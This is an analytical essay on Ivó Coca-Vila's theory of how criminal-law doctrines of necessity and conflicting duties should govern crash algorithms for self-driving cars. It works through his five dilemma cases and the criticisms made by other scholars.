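# Ivó Coca-Vila on Necessity, Conflicting Duties and Crash Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars

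## Coca-Vila's question and the criminal-law rules he starts from

A crash algorithm is a rule, set in advance, for what a self-driving car does when some harm is unavoidable. If the brakes fail on a narrow street, for example, the car may have to hit either a wall or a pedestrian. Ivó Coca-Vila, a Spanish scholar of criminal law, argues that lawyers already have the materials for such rules. Lawyers have long had to decide when a person in danger may shift that danger onto someone else, and he wants cars to follow the same principles.

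Coca-Vila defended his doctoral thesis at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 2015, and it came out in 2016 as *La colisión de deberes en Derecho penal* ("The Collision of Duties in Criminal Law"). He then held research posts at the University of Freiburg until 2019 and has been an associate professor at Pompeu Fabra since 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Prof. Dr. Ivó Coca-Vila, LL.M*, his staff profile there. Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, an article for the journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, applied the theory of the book to five imagined crashes. He has since taken a similar line on hospitals: Coca Vila (2021), in *Triaje y colisión de deberes jurídico-penal*, argued that the law may not threaten doctors with punishment to make them save the patient with the best prospects. (His Spanish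 publications print the surname without a hyphen.)

### A standard for the car, set before the crash

Coca-Vila wants to settle the "standard of behaviour" that programmers should give the car. He leaves aside whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the user is responsible for the damage after a crash. He assumes that every dilemma has an outcome the law can accept as right, so he looks for justifications rather than excuses. A justification makes a normally forbidden act lawful, while an excuse only spares the actor blame for an act that remains unlawful, which doesn't help a programmer who needs to know what the car should do.

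Coca-Vila expected self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, and cited a forecast of 90 per cent fewer accidents. But some crashes will remain, because software has errors and can be hacked, pedestrians and wild animals run into the road, and no car can stop instantly. He also repeated the manufacturers' forecast that fully autonomous cars would be on sale by 2020 at the latest, but none was on the market by the end of that year.

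When a human is driving, lawyers can avoid the hard question. They can say that the driver swerved by instinct and had no control, or that the driver acted unlawfully but deserves no blame. They can also decline to set any rule and hope that tragic cases will resolve themselves, which keeps the legal system from "dirtying its hands", as Coca-Vila puts it. None of this works for a crash algorithm, because its designer is in no danger, has time to think, and writes a general rule for a whole class of cases. The designer also cannot abstain, since the car will do something in a crash whether or not anyone thought about it.

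Coca-Vila also opposes leaving the choice to each carmaker or owner. He rejects a ban on the cars because it would give up the large fall in accidents. He also rejects letting the car learn its emergency behaviour from human drivers, because people often act irrationally in emergencies and he wants the fairest solution.

In the ancient puzzle of the plank of Carneades, a shipwrecked sailor saves his own life by killing the companion who shares his plank. The sailor knows whom he is killing, but a programmer writing a rule in advance doesn't know who the victims will be, or even whether the situation will ever arise. Coca-Vila thinks this makes it easier to defend a rule that ends in somebody's death, though he says little about why. The same uncertainty could also be used against him. If nobody knows which side of a crash they will be on, perhaps everyone should want the rule with the fewest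 deaths, which he rejects.

### Autonomy and solidarity

He builds the alternative from two principles. Under the autonomy principle, each person runs their own sphere of freedom and bears its consequences, bad luck included. People must therefore see to it that no harm spreads from their own sphere into anyone else's. It follows too that a misfortune nobody is responsible for stays where it falls. Lawyers express this last rule in a Latin tag, *casum sentit dominus*, roughly "the owner bears the accident", which criminal law took over from civil law and civil law from Rome. The *dominus* was originally the owner of a damaged thing. Coca-Vila uses the word for the default bearer of the harm, meaning the person who must suffer a misfortune unless there is a special reason to shift it to someone else. (Who that is in a given crash can be surprisingly hard to say.)

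The solidarity principle is the limited, exceptional duty to help others or to tolerate minor losses for their sake. *La colisión entre razones de obligación en Derecho penal* (Coca Vila, 2017), a condensed Spanish restatement of the book, grounds this duty in freedom too. A right to run one's own life is of little use without the means to do so, and institutions such as the family and the state exist partly to secure those means. Strangers therefore owe each other a little, but belonging to the same legal community doesn't oblige anyone to accept a life-changing injury for another's benefit.

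Together the principles form a scale based on how the person who would suffer the harm is connected with the danger. If that person is fully responsible for the danger, as a deliberate attacker is, the threatened person has an almost unlimited right of self-defence. If that person is only partly responsible, for example through carelessness, the weaker right of defensive necessity applies. The threatened person may then shift the danger onto the careless person unless the interest saved is worth substantially less than the one harmed, so the shift is allowed when the two interests are equal.

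Aggressive necessity means shifting a danger onto an uninvolved person. Only solidarity can justify this, so the conditions are strict. The interest saved must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the public emergency services must be unable to help. Where no rule on the scale applies, the person it would fall on by default must bear the harm.

The border between the two kinds of necessity is less sharp than the scale makes it look. In *Entre la responsabilidad y la solidaridad*, an early article on defensive necessity, Coca Vila (2011) treated the question of how closely a person must be linked to a danger from their own sphere as an open problem. The answer decides whether a tie between the interests is resolved for or against that person.

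Coca-Vila's statutory model for aggressive necessity is § 34 of the German Criminal Code. The English text in *Necessity*, a University of Nottingham page on national laws, covers someone who faces an imminent danger to "life, limb, freedom, honour, property or another legal interest" and has no other way to avert it. An act that averts the danger from oneself or another is lawful if it is an adequate means and the protected interest "substantially outweighs the one interfered with". That comparison depends in particular on the legal interests affected and the degree of danger to each.

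A hiker will freeze to death in a snowstorm unless he breaks into a locked hut whose owner has nothing to do with the storm. The cold threatens the hiker, so by default he bears it, but a life substantially outweighs a door, so the owner has to put up with the damage. On Coca-Vila's account the break-in is justified, but the owner can still claim compensation from the hiker afterwards. If the hiker faced only an uncomfortable night, he would have to stay outside. He would also have to stay outside if the hut had room for only one person and he could get in only by throwing out someone who would then freeze, because one life does not outweigh another. If the owner had instead carelessly set fire to the hiker's tent, defensive necessity would apply, and the hiker could break the door even to save equipment worth no more than the door.

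### The case for the lesser evil, and against it

These rules are much more complicated than telling the car to cause as little harm as possible. Under that approach, the principle of the lesser evil, the car adds up the expected harm on each side and chooses the smaller total. This is the main alternative Coca-Vila has to answer, since he spends less time on the proposal that the car should always protect its passenger.

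Coca-Vila reports a respectable case for choosing the lesser evil. One argument is that the law should settle conflicts involving a car on the same principle as conflicts between human beings, and many lawyers think that necessity already rests on the lesser evil. He concedes that this is the general view among English-speaking criminal lawyers and that it still has some support in continental Europe. The principle has the "charm of simplicity", and the public accepts it easily. It also suits computers, because a car might have time to add up the harms in the second before an impact, and a human driver would not.

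His first objection is that the weighing is indeterminate. Nobody has settled what should be weighed, or how to convert a broken leg, a small risk of death and a wrecked van into one unit. Some supporters admit that weighing yields only guidelines, not specific solutions. A judge can work with a guideline, but software needs a definite answer. Coca-Vila adds an example from outside traffic, in which a father can rescue only one of two drowning people and one of them is his child. Under the theory, the father must weigh everything relevant, but there is no test of relevance to settle whether the relationship counts.

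This is a fair complaint, but it also applies in part to his own rules. "Substantially outweighs" is not a number either, and he himself calls a mathematical treatment of the factors "wishful thinking". *The limits of the normativization of criminal law in necessity scenarios*, a review essay on the 2016 book, argues that his theory has to fall back on the traditional weighing of goods at decisive moments. He can reply that weighing comes second in his scheme, after responsibility for the danger has determined how large the difference between the interests must be. That leaves less to dispute but adds steps. Lerman and Dias, in *Introducción*, the preface to a 2018 journal debate on the book, call his critique of interest-weighing devastating but also say that his method is much more complex than the dominant one. That complexity is a real drawback for people who must turn the method into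 code.

Coca-Vila's second objection is that existing law doesn't follow a lesser-evil principle. An owner may destroy a valuable thing on a whim. A person under attack may inflict a worse injury than the attacker threatened. Courts punish an intentional killing more severely than a negligent one, although the loss is the same. Simply counting harms explains none of these rules. A subtler utilitarian would answer that they reduce harm in the long run, for instance because strong self-defence rights deter attackers. Coca-Vila mentions this kind of argument later, in a dispute about motorcycle helmets, but he doesn't answer it here. So the objection works well against a car that adds up the harm in each crash, but less well against a lesser-evil rule that lawmakers choose for its long-term effects.

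The third objection is the most important. A sensible person will give up a car to avoid a serious injury, because both losses would be their own. The lesser-evil principle treats society as if a single person held all the interests in a crash and could move losses around among them. Coca-Vila calls this a false analogy. That I would sacrifice my car to save my own leg does not explain why the law should let someone sacrifice it to save a stranger. On his view, the person who suffers the harm is owed a reason addressed to them. A greater gain to others is not such a reason, but responsibility for the danger is, and so is solidarity within narrow limits.

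He therefore reads § 34 as basing the duty to tolerate harm on solidarity and imposing it only when the difference in interests is large. Michael Pawlik, who supervised Coca-Vila's research at Freiburg, similarly describes aggressive necessity in *Solidaridad como categoría de legitimación jurídicopenal* (2017) as a challenge to any liberal criminal law, because it obliges an innocent person to put up with an intrusion. The wording of § 34 gives Coca-Vila's reading some support, since a legislature that cared only about minimizing total harm would not have needed to require that one interest "substantially" outweigh the other. But a defender of the lesser-evil view can reply that this margin guards against mistakes in the weighing.

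That defender has a better reply, which does not depend on the single owner. Before any crash, each of us is more likely to be among the many than to be the one. Self-interested people could therefore agree to a rule of least harm, and such an agreement is easy to imagine because the programmer does not know who the victims will be. Coca-Vila answers that a definite group of people may pledge, openly or tacitly, to help each other and so lower the risk for all of them, but that a whole legal community is not such a group. He says that freedom consists partly in coming to terms with what one has received undeservedly. His answer seems plausible for the law in general but less convincing for road traffic, whose participants look rather like a definite group that accepts a common danger under common rules.

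### When duties conflict

Necessity covers a person who escapes danger by harming someone else. But in some crashes the passenger is safe and the car cannot avoid hitting one of two other people. Coca-Vila analyses these cases using the theory of conflicting duties from his book *Conflicting Duties in Criminal Law* (2019). He remarks there that English-speaking scholars are interested in necessity but have hardly noticed conflict of duties as a separate defence.

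Coca-Vila separates two distinctions that many lawyers treat as one. The first is between prohibitions, which are duties to refrain from an act, and mandates, which are duties to perform one. The second is between negative duties not to harm others and positive duties to aid them. Negative and positive duties differ in their basis, and a person can breach either kind by acting or by failing to act. For example, someone who never repairs a loose roof tile breaches a negative duty by omission when it falls on a passer-by, while a father who gives away his sick child's medicine breaches a positive duty through an act.

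A ground of obligation is a reason that would create a duty if it stood alone, but does not bind while it conflicts with another. Suppose that a father's two children are drowning and he can reach only one. Each child's danger is a ground of obligation, but he cannot have a duty to save both, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. For Coca-Vila, ordering him to save both would be as pointless as ordering a man who can't swim to swim. Coca-Vila takes the idea from Kant, who held that only grounds of obligation collide, never duties themselves. It also explains why a father who stands by and saves neither child answers for one homicide, not two. Lerman and Dias report that the Argentine scholar Alejandra Verde disagrees and holds that real duties collide in these cases.

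A collision of duties occurs when one agent faces two grounds of obligation and can satisfy only one. Most German scholars reserve the term for two mandates. Coca-Vila also applies it to prohibitions, because a car that must hit one of two people faces two of them. The law can resolve a collision by turning the stronger ground into the duty or, if the grounds are equal, by requiring the agent to satisfy either one. Coca-Vila adds a third option, which he says criminal lawyers have not explored: reducing both demands until the agent can meet them together. A doctor with one last dose of blood and two patients might give each of them half, so that both survive with some injury. Giving one patient the full dose would spare that patient any harm but leave the other to die.

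Coca-Vila looks for the stronger ground by first comparing the two potential victims. He asks whether either of them caused the danger and how much each stands to lose. He turns to the tie between the agent and each victim, such as a father's to his child, only if this comparison shows no difference. Nobody in his crash cases has a tie of that sort, so he relies entirely on the comparison between the victims. He sometimes writes that the car has an "obligation", but he puts the word in quotation marks, and responsibility for what the car does lies with the designer or with a user who can change the settings.

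## When the passenger can be saved only by hitting bystanders

The simplest crash algorithm would always protect the people inside the car. Nick Belay defended this rule in 2015 because, as Coca-Vila quotes him, self-preservation is "both ethically neutral and societally accepted". Under Belay's rule, the car may run down anyone if its passenger would otherwise die.

Another argument for the rule is that self-driving cars can reduce road deaths only if people buy them, and people may not buy a car that might sacrifice them. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published survey evidence for this worry in *Science* in 2016. According to El Cronista's *¿Manejarías un autónomo que te mataría para salvar a otros?*, a press report on the survey, most of the Americans they questioned wanted cars to kill one passenger rather than run over ten pedestrians, but most also said they would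 not buy such a car. Coca-Vila calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each buyer does what is safest for themselves and everyone ends up less safe.

Coca-Vila replies that a passenger's wish to survive does not make a killing lawful. The pedestrian has rights too, and does not have to give them up because somebody else badly wants to live. A rule that puts the passenger first also contradicts itself once everybody adopts it, since all the people in a crash want to survive and the law cannot put each of them first. Coca-Vila lets the passenger's wishes count when following them harms no third party, so a passenger could presumably choose between hitting a wall and rolling into a ditch.

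As for the market, Coca-Vila points out that the law can reject passenger priority without requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save larger numbers, which he also opposes. He wants legislation to settle how crash algorithms work, and he expects buyers to stop worrying about the "terrifying idea" of a car that kills its owner for the benefit of society.

This seems too optimistic. His own rules let the passenger die in some crashes, and a buyer may not care whether the reason was the number of lives saved or the autonomy principle. A uniform law would help in another way, because no carmaker could attract customers with a more protective car. Atilla Kasap urges early regulation for this reason, before cars that favour their occupants gain a competitive advantage and become the norm. Buyers could still keep their old cars. But the survey result concerns a car that sacrifices one passenger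 to save ten pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about a car that merely will not kill a bystander to save its passenger.

*Ethics of Self-driving Cars* (2022) proposes a compromise in which carmakers choose the cars' settings in advance, legislators impose limits and buyers take part in the deliberation. The paper cites Coca-Vila as an example of the approach it avoids, relying solely on duties and rights. He could accept a role for buyers, but only in decisions about risks to themselves.

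### The pedestrian on the pavement

In the first of Coca-Vila's five dilemmas, a car's brakes suddenly fail. The only passenger will die unless the car mounts the pavement, where it would certainly kill a pedestrian. Coca-Vila assumes that the passenger is unwilling to die for the pedestrian and that the two have no special relationship, such as father and child.

The passenger could claim self-defence only against someone fully responsible for the danger, and the pedestrian has attacked nobody. Defensive necessity requires partial responsibility. It might apply if the pedestrian had carelessly damaged the brakes, but this one was just walking along. The remaining option is aggressive necessity, which requires that no emergency service can help in time. None can arrive in the second before the impact. But the passenger's interest must also substantially outweigh the pedestrian's, and it doesn't,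 because each could lose their life and there is no relevant difference in the probability of death. The passenger therefore has no justification for shifting the danger and must bear it, although Coca-Vila accepts that the passenger may have done nothing to deserve it.

The result depends on the two interests being equal. If the only thing on the pavement were a parked bicycle, the car could wreck it, just as the freezing hiker could break into the hut. If the pedestrian would escape with a bruise, the car could probably mount the pavement as well. A crushed leg would presumably be too much to ask of a stranger. Coca-Vila doesn't discuss these variants, but they seem to follow from his rules. If so, a programmer can't simply write "never mount the pavement", because the car has to estimate how badly it would hurt the person there.

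The German necessity provision requires an imminent danger, which creates a further difficulty for the programmer. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, accepts that such a danger exists once the car meets a life-threatening obstacle, but notes that lawyers have to judge the programmer's earlier conduct. This makes no difference in the pavement case, where the passenger's claim fails anyway, but it could matter in the bicycle case. Coca-Vila avoids the problem by asking only how the car should behave, but a programmer who follows his standard would also want to know whether doing so is lawful.

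Coca-Vila adds in a note that travelling by car is a free act, and that people who start a hazardous activity have to accept its consequences. He doesn't need this argument to reach his answer, and it is doubtful that riding in a self-driving car makes anyone responsible for what it does. Guerra Espinosa and Tisné Niemann (2021), in *Vehículos autónomos y estado de necesidad*, discuss the reverse case. A fully automated car swerves away from some road workers and heads for a policeman, who shoots out a tyre to save himself. The car hits a wall and its passengers die.

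Guerra Espinosa and Tisné Niemann would allow the policeman to shoot at the tyre under the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a death as a side effect of a lawful act but not as its means. They would not allow him to shoot the passengers, even if the car would stop only once everyone inside was dead. They doubt that defensive necessity could cover the shot at the tyre, because the passengers have no control over the car and the software made the choice that endangered the policeman. They were not replying to Coca-Vila, but if they are right, the passenger in Coca-Vila's dilemma is as blameless as the pedestrian. The passenger still bears the harm, because that is where the danger fell and nobody else has to take it over.

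### The children in the emergency lane

The third dilemma looks similar. A passenger will die unless the car enters an emergency braking lane, a bed of sand for stopping vehicles whose brakes have failed. The software detects two children playing in the sand, and the car will certainly kill them if it enters. Coca-Vila says most continental lawyers would find this case easy. The children are not responsible for the danger, the car would have to steer actively towards them, and their interests are at least equal to the passenger's. Aggressive necessity therefore fails, as it did in the pavement case, and the passenger dies.

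Coca-Vila reaches the opposite conclusion, that the car must enter the lane. He objects that the usual analysis takes for granted that the passenger bears the harm by default. Lawyers rarely ask how they know who the default bearer is, because it is obvious in standard examples such as the freezing hiker or a shipwrecked sailor who wants to grab somebody else's lifebuoy. In such cases, they look at whom the danger will hit if nobody intervenes.

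He uses another example to show that this method can go wrong. A driver has lost control of a lorry, which is rolling downhill towards a man who is parking his SUV. Two children are playing ball in the road behind the SUV. The man sees both the lorry and the children, stops parking and accelerates out of the way. The lorry kills the children. If he had stayed, he and the lorry driver would have suffered serious injuries, but nobody would have died.

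On a purely physical view, the danger threatened the man in the SUV, and he shifted it onto two uninvolved children. He would be guilty of a double homicide, and necessity could not justify it, since two children died so that he could avoid injury. Coca-Vila finds this unacceptable because moving one's own car out of the path of a runaway lorry is an ordinary use of one's freedom, and the children had no right to keep the man there as a shield. On his view, the danger threatened the children from the start.

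He therefore determines the default bearer in three stages. He first asks what injury the danger will foreseeably cause. He then considers the lawful moves that everyone near the danger is free or obliged to make. The moves that count are legally neutral ones, which he describes as "foreseeable, ubiquitous or common" behaviour. He decides who must bear the harm only after discounting those moves.

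A prior plan makes neutrality easier to establish. Coca-Vila borrows an example from the German criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs, in which a signalman follows the railway's contingency plan and switches a train to a side track to prevent a head-on collision. A disoriented passenger is standing on the side track and will die. In Coca-Vila's view, the signalman has only carried out the plan and has not shifted the danger onto a new victim.

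The table compares the cases. Coca-Vila doesn't take the pavement case through the three stages himself, so its row is this report's application of his test.

| Case | Predicted victim | Lawful or expected move | Default bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car beside the pavement | The passenger | None, as cars must stay off the pavement | The passenger |
| Lorry and SUV | The man in the SUV | He drives away | The two children behind him |
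| Railway | People facing the head-on collision | The signalman switches the train under the plan | The person on the side track |
| Emergency lane | The passenger | The car turns into the lane | The two children in the sand |

When the danger falls on the children by default, the children are the ones who need aggressive necessity to justify shifting it to the passenger. Their interests would have to substantially outweigh the passenger's. Coca-Vila doesn't add lives together, so he treats the interests as equivalent even though there are two children. The children's claim therefore fails for the same reason that the passenger's claim did in the pavement case.

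### Whether the two answers fit together

The two answers are consistent if the layout of the road determines who has to allow for a runaway car. A pedestrian can rely on cars staying off the pavement, and a passenger can rely on an emergency lane being there for cars that can't stop. Coca-Vila supports both answers by citing the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who reach a similar result on the pavement case and hold that there is a general obligation to behave predictably. The shared idea seems to be that people can organise their lives around conduct they can foresee.

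In his notes, Coca-Vila extends the idea to cases without an emergency plan. A driver who has lost control in the third lane of a motorway may not cross to the first lane and so change the victim, because the lanes already settle to some extent what other drivers can expect. If a car that can't brake is heading for a group of pedestrians walking in the road, there are no such lanes between them. All of them are default bearers, and those whom the car would have missed have no better claim than those in its path, though he notes that Jakobs is less certain of this. A painted line can therefore be enough to decide who bears a danger, and the kerb presumably works in the same way, which would explain the result in the pavement case.

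The lorry example supports the emergency-lane answer less than Coca-Vila suggests, though it does show that we can't always decide who should bear a danger by its physical path. The man in the SUV only gets out of the way, and somebody else's lorry kills the children, whereas in the emergency lane the passenger's own car kills the bystanders. Under the autonomy principle, it should matter whose vehicle it is. The signalman is a closer parallel, since he actively sends a train towards someone. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the existence of a plan.

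Coca-Vila says that a plan need not impose a legal duty, and that it is enough if people generally expect the move. But once every car runs the same program, people will come to expect whatever the program does. If all carmakers programmed their cars to enter occupied emergency lanes, people would expect them to enter, and the children would bear the harm. If they all programmed their cars to stay out, the passenger would bear it. Either program would create the expectation that justifies it. Similarly, if cars regularly mounted the pavement to save their passengers, that would become foreseeable and common too, and the second stage of the test would bring back Belay's rule.

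Coca-Vila doesn't discuss this circularity, but he has a partial answer to it. He allows only lawful moves at his second stage, and he wants legislators rather than carmakers to settle the algorithms. He could therefore say that only public rules, made independently of the carmakers' code, fix the expected course. This would keep cars off the pavement, but it wouldn't settle the case of the emergency lane, because whoever built the lane presumably assumed that it would be empty. The lane's existence therefore doesn't show whether a car may enter it when children are there.

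Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that choosing the values for these algorithms is a political question. They think a community has to decide what it wants from its roads and how to get it, and that studying what one driver ought to do won't settle the matter. This fits Coca-Vila's call for legislation, but it makes his answer to the third dilemma look more like a proposal to lawmakers than a conclusion he can draw from existing law.

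The children's ignorance is a further difficulty. Coca-Vila's test doesn't depend on fault, and the person on the side track bears the harm despite being "disoriented". On his view, bad luck includes being in the wrong place without knowing it. But if predictable conduct matters because people can adapt to it, ignorance should matter too. Small children can't read a warning sign, and they may see only a large sandpit. The passenger chose to travel by car. If that choice counts against the passenger in the pavement case, as Coca-Vila suggests in a note, it should also count against the passenger here, but he doesn't mention it. He could drop the note without weakening his argument about the first dilemma. He would then have to defend his answer to the third on the allocation of space alone, without appealing to fair warning.

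Simpler rules would avoid some of these problems. Bryant Walker Smith, in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, suggests weighting general rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accepting that this will sometimes fail. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path only if it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor's rule is about obstacles rather than failed brakes, but if extended to Coca-Vila's cases, it would keep the car off the pavement and out of the occupied lane. Smith's rules would probably have the same effect if avoiding humans had enough weight. Both approaches treat the two cases alike, which many people will find more natural, but neither lets the passenger benefit from a lane built to save them.

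### The Anglo-American comparison and the word "must"

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio also drew on the law of necessity in 2017, but he used English and American cases. In 1884 an English court convicted the shipwrecked sailors Dudley and Stephens of murder because they had killed a companion for food. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would certainly kill the weaker one. Santoni de Sio stresses that this exception was narrow. The weaker twin was preventing the other's survival, she would have died soon in any case, and a public authority had examined the facts and given permission.

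The pedestrian on the pavement meets none of these conditions, so Santoni de Sio and Coca-Vila agree about the first dilemma, though for different reasons. Santoni de Sio relies on the pedestrian's right to life and on the heavy duty of care that courts place on drivers because cars are dangerous. A carmaker has a contract with its customer, but it may not fulfil that contract by harming a stranger. He thinks the duty to avoid pedestrians probably holds even when the passenger will die as a result, and he wants roads and traffic rules that make such a choice very unlikely.

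Santoni de Sio doesn't discuss an emergency lane with children in it, but his principles seem to conflict with Coca-Vila's view. He rejects programs that systematically hit people who would be involved in the accident only because of the car's decision, and on an ordinary reading the children are such people. Coca-Vila would answer that they were involved from the outset because of where they were playing. The children also don't meet the first two conditions from the twins' case, since they don't threaten the passenger and would otherwise live. A public authority presumably approved the lane, but that is not the same as approving their deaths. Santoni de Sio adds that conventions among carmakers cannot replace established legal principles where lives are at stake. He would leave the rules to a public authority, preferably an elected one, which is also the best answer to the problem of self-created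 expectations.

Coca-Vila claims that the car *must* enter the lane, not merely that it may. In *Los límites de la normativización del Derecho penal en situaciones de necesidad*, a review essay on the 2016 book, Cuello Contreras (2022) argues that the law can't oblige anyone to kill to save a life, however strong their duty to the person in danger. When the interests at stake are of equal value, he gives the duty to refrain from harm priority over the duty to rescue, and he would treat many of the actions Coca-Vila considers obligatory as merely permitted. He was writing about the book rather than the article on cars, but under his priority rule the car would have to stay out of the lane.

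Coca-Vila can reply that entering the lane only carries out an existing plan, so the duty is to give the passenger the use of the lane rather than to kill anybody. His argument then depends heavily on the plan again. Even if he is right about the plan, his own premises do not require him to say that the car "must" enter the lane. In his example, the man in the SUV was free to drive away but not obliged to. A passenger who would rather die than kill two children harms no third party by saying so, and Coca-Vila allows the passenger's wishes to count in that situation. His argument seems to support, at most, a default setting that enters the lane and that the passenger can switch off.

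## When one side is at fault or has more lives at stake

In Coca-Vila's second dilemma, the group with more lives at stake is also the one at fault. A car is driving at the correct speed along a city road when about ten young adults run recklessly into its path. The car swerves towards the hard shoulder, but its sensors then detect an elderly cyclist at the spot where it is about to hit the crash barrier. The cyclist will almost certainly die if the car keeps going, and the young adults will die if it steers back. The passenger is safe either way.

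### The reckless group and the cyclist

Because the passenger is safe, this is a collision of duties. One prohibition protects the cyclist and several protect the young adults, and the car can't comply with all of them. Coca-Vila therefore compares the potential victims, starting with their responsibility for the danger.

Self-defence does not apply, because the young adults are careless but are not attacking anyone. Aggressive necessity does not apply either, because they caused the danger by breaking a traffic rule. Since they are partly responsible, the relevant rule is defensive necessity, which Coca-Vila calls the "younger sister" of self-defence. That rule resolves a tie against whoever carelessly caused the danger, so the group could be saved by harming the cyclist only if their interests substantially outweighed his.

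Coca-Vila names three factors for comparing interests:

- **The kind of interest.** Life, bodily integrity and property can be ranked fairly objectively by looking at the penalties that the criminal code attaches to violating each.
- **The extent of the harm.** Freedom normally ranks above property, but the owner of a huge burning shopping mall may have a stronger interest than people whom fire-fighters briefly prevent from moving about.
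- **The probability of the harm.** A driver taking a critically ill person to hospital may break the speed limit if this puts nobody in specific danger, because the threat to the patient is concrete and the threat to road safety is abstract.

Coca-Vila also rejects adding lives together, so the cyclist's legal position is the same whether his death would save one person or ten. He rejects ranking lives too, so an ailing old man counts for as much as a recent Nobel laureate. The comparison is therefore between the cyclist and any one of the young adults. Coca-Vila assumes that they all face the same risk, which makes their interests equal. He resolves the tie in the cyclist's favour, so the car must steer back towards the group.

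Coca-Vila applies the ban on adding to lesser harms as well as to lives. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he says that the law can't leave one person to drown in order to spare 1,000 people a jellyfish sting each. Most people will agree, but the example doesn't rule out adding up deaths. Someone can consistently refuse to add up small pains against a life and still add up deaths against a death. None of the 1,000 swimmers has a complaint nearly as serious as drowning, whereas each of the ten young adults stands to lose exactly what the cyclist does.

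The bans also don't make everyone's claim equal in every crash, since people can face different risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cyclist would have a 60 per cent chance of dying if hit, and each of the ten young adults a 15 per cent chance. A car that minimized expected deaths would compare 0.6 with 1.5 and hit the cyclist, whereas one that followed Coca-Vila would compare 60 per cent with 15 per cent and steer towards the group. Now suppose that the car would only clip the cyclist, with a 2 per cent risk of death, while each of the others faced an 80 per cent risk. Any one of them would then probably have a substantially weightier interest than the cyclist, and the car would have to hit the cyclist even though the group was at fault.

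All eleven lives have the same value, whatever the cyclist's age. Coca-Vila accepts in a note that age or sex may affect the risk, because an accident that kills an old person may not kill a young athlete. The cyclist's age can therefore strengthen his claim by making a collision more dangerous for him.

### Ten deaths for a careless crossing

The obvious objection is that ten deaths are much worse than one, and that carelessness is a very slight reason to die. Nearly everyone has crossed a road without looking properly. A court would at most fine the ten for it, but under the car's program they would die.

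In reply to the point about numbers, Coca-Vila asks why the old man's right of defence should depend on how many people caused the danger. If only one reckless pedestrian had run into the road, many people would agree that the car shouldn't kill a blameless cyclist to save him. If nine more people run out after the first, the cyclist is no more responsible than before, yet a rule that counts lives would now take away his protection. This reply is strong, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that individual rights can be overridden once enough lives are at stake, perhaps at some number higher than ten. Coca-Vila allows no such threshold, and says that one life is worth exactly the same as 100.

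Coca-Vila can reply to the objection that the fault is slight by saying that the deaths are not a punishment. Unlike a court setting a fine, the car cannot let everybody live. Somebody will bear the danger, and fault only determines who that is when the interests are equal.

It is also unclear how much the group's negligence matters to Coca-Vila's result. Suppose the group had crossed carefully. They would still have been in the car's original path, with the cyclist off to the side. If the layout of the road decides who bears a danger by default, as Coca-Vila says about motorway lanes, the group would probably have to bear it anyway, because ten equal interests don't outweigh one. But if we start from the moment after the swerve, the car is heading for the cyclist, and without the group's negligence there would be no ground for shifting the danger back to them. Fault gives the same answer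 whichever moment we choose, which is an advantage for a programmer.

The disadvantage is that the car has to recognize fault. It would have to determine, for each pedestrian, whether they ignored a red light or the light was broken. Suppose nine ran out recklessly and the tenth was trying to pull a friend back. Coca-Vila treats claims as individual, so the tenth person's claim should be as good as the cyclist's, and defensive necessity no longer settles the case between those two. Because of the ban on adding, the programmer can't deal with this by treating the group as a unit.

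### The rider without a helmet

In the fifth dilemma, a car in the right-hand lane of a motorway is about to hit a motorcyclist from behind. The motorcyclist has no helmet and will die if hit. The car can avoid the collision only by crossing into the next lane, where it will hit and mildly injure another motorcyclist, who is wearing a helmet and modern protective gear. The car's occupant will be unharmed.

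A car that minimized harm in each crash would always hit the better-protected rider. Coca-Vila notes that a utilitarian who chose general rules might reject that policy because it would discourage people from protecting themselves and so cause more harm in the long run.

Coca-Vila's own analysis again starts with responsibility. The rider without a helmet broke a safety rule but did not endanger the other rider, so neither self-defence nor defensive necessity applies. Given the lanes, the harm falls by default on the unprotected rider. The remaining justification is aggressive necessity, under which a life would normally easily outweigh a mild injury.

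People who expose themselves to danger have a weaker claim on the solidarity of others. In Coca-Vila's example, a mountaineer who sets out without suitable equipment may pull down a hut to save his life, but not to avoid a moderate risk of a minor injury. Their claim is weaker only if the carelessness is connected with the emergency. A climber who ignores the weather reports on the Matterhorn and then breaks an ankle in an accidental fall keeps the full right to be rescued, because the fall had nothing to do with the weather. The missing helmet is an intermediate case, since it didn't cause the crash but made its consequences for the rider much worse.

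Coca-Vila considers three ways to treat it. The table also shows what each would imply if the protected rider faced a broken bone. The first entry in that column is an inference from his rules.

| Treatment of the missing helmet | Protected rider faces mild injuries | Protected rider faces a broken bone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Hit the protected rider | Probably hit the protected rider |
| Weigh the interests as if the rider had worn one | Let the unprotected rider die | Let the unprotected rider die |
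| Allow a shift only to save a vastly greater interest | Hit the protected rider | Let the unprotected rider die |

If the car ignored the missing helmet, the unprotected rider would gain from breaking the law. With a helmet, this rider too would have faced only slight injuries, so the interests would have been equal and the car would have had to stay in its lane. Coca-Vila thinks nobody could explain this to the law-abiding rider. If the car instead treated both riders as if they wore helmets, it would condemn the unprotected one to death for carelessness. He finds this too harsh, because the law requires some solidarity even with a deliberate attacker, whom a defender may not injure in an extremely disproportionate way.

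He therefore chooses the limited right. The interest saved must be *vastly* greater than the one harmed, whereas ordinary aggressive necessity requires only that it be substantially greater. A life vastly outweighs a slight injury that will heal, so the car must change lanes and hit the protected rider.

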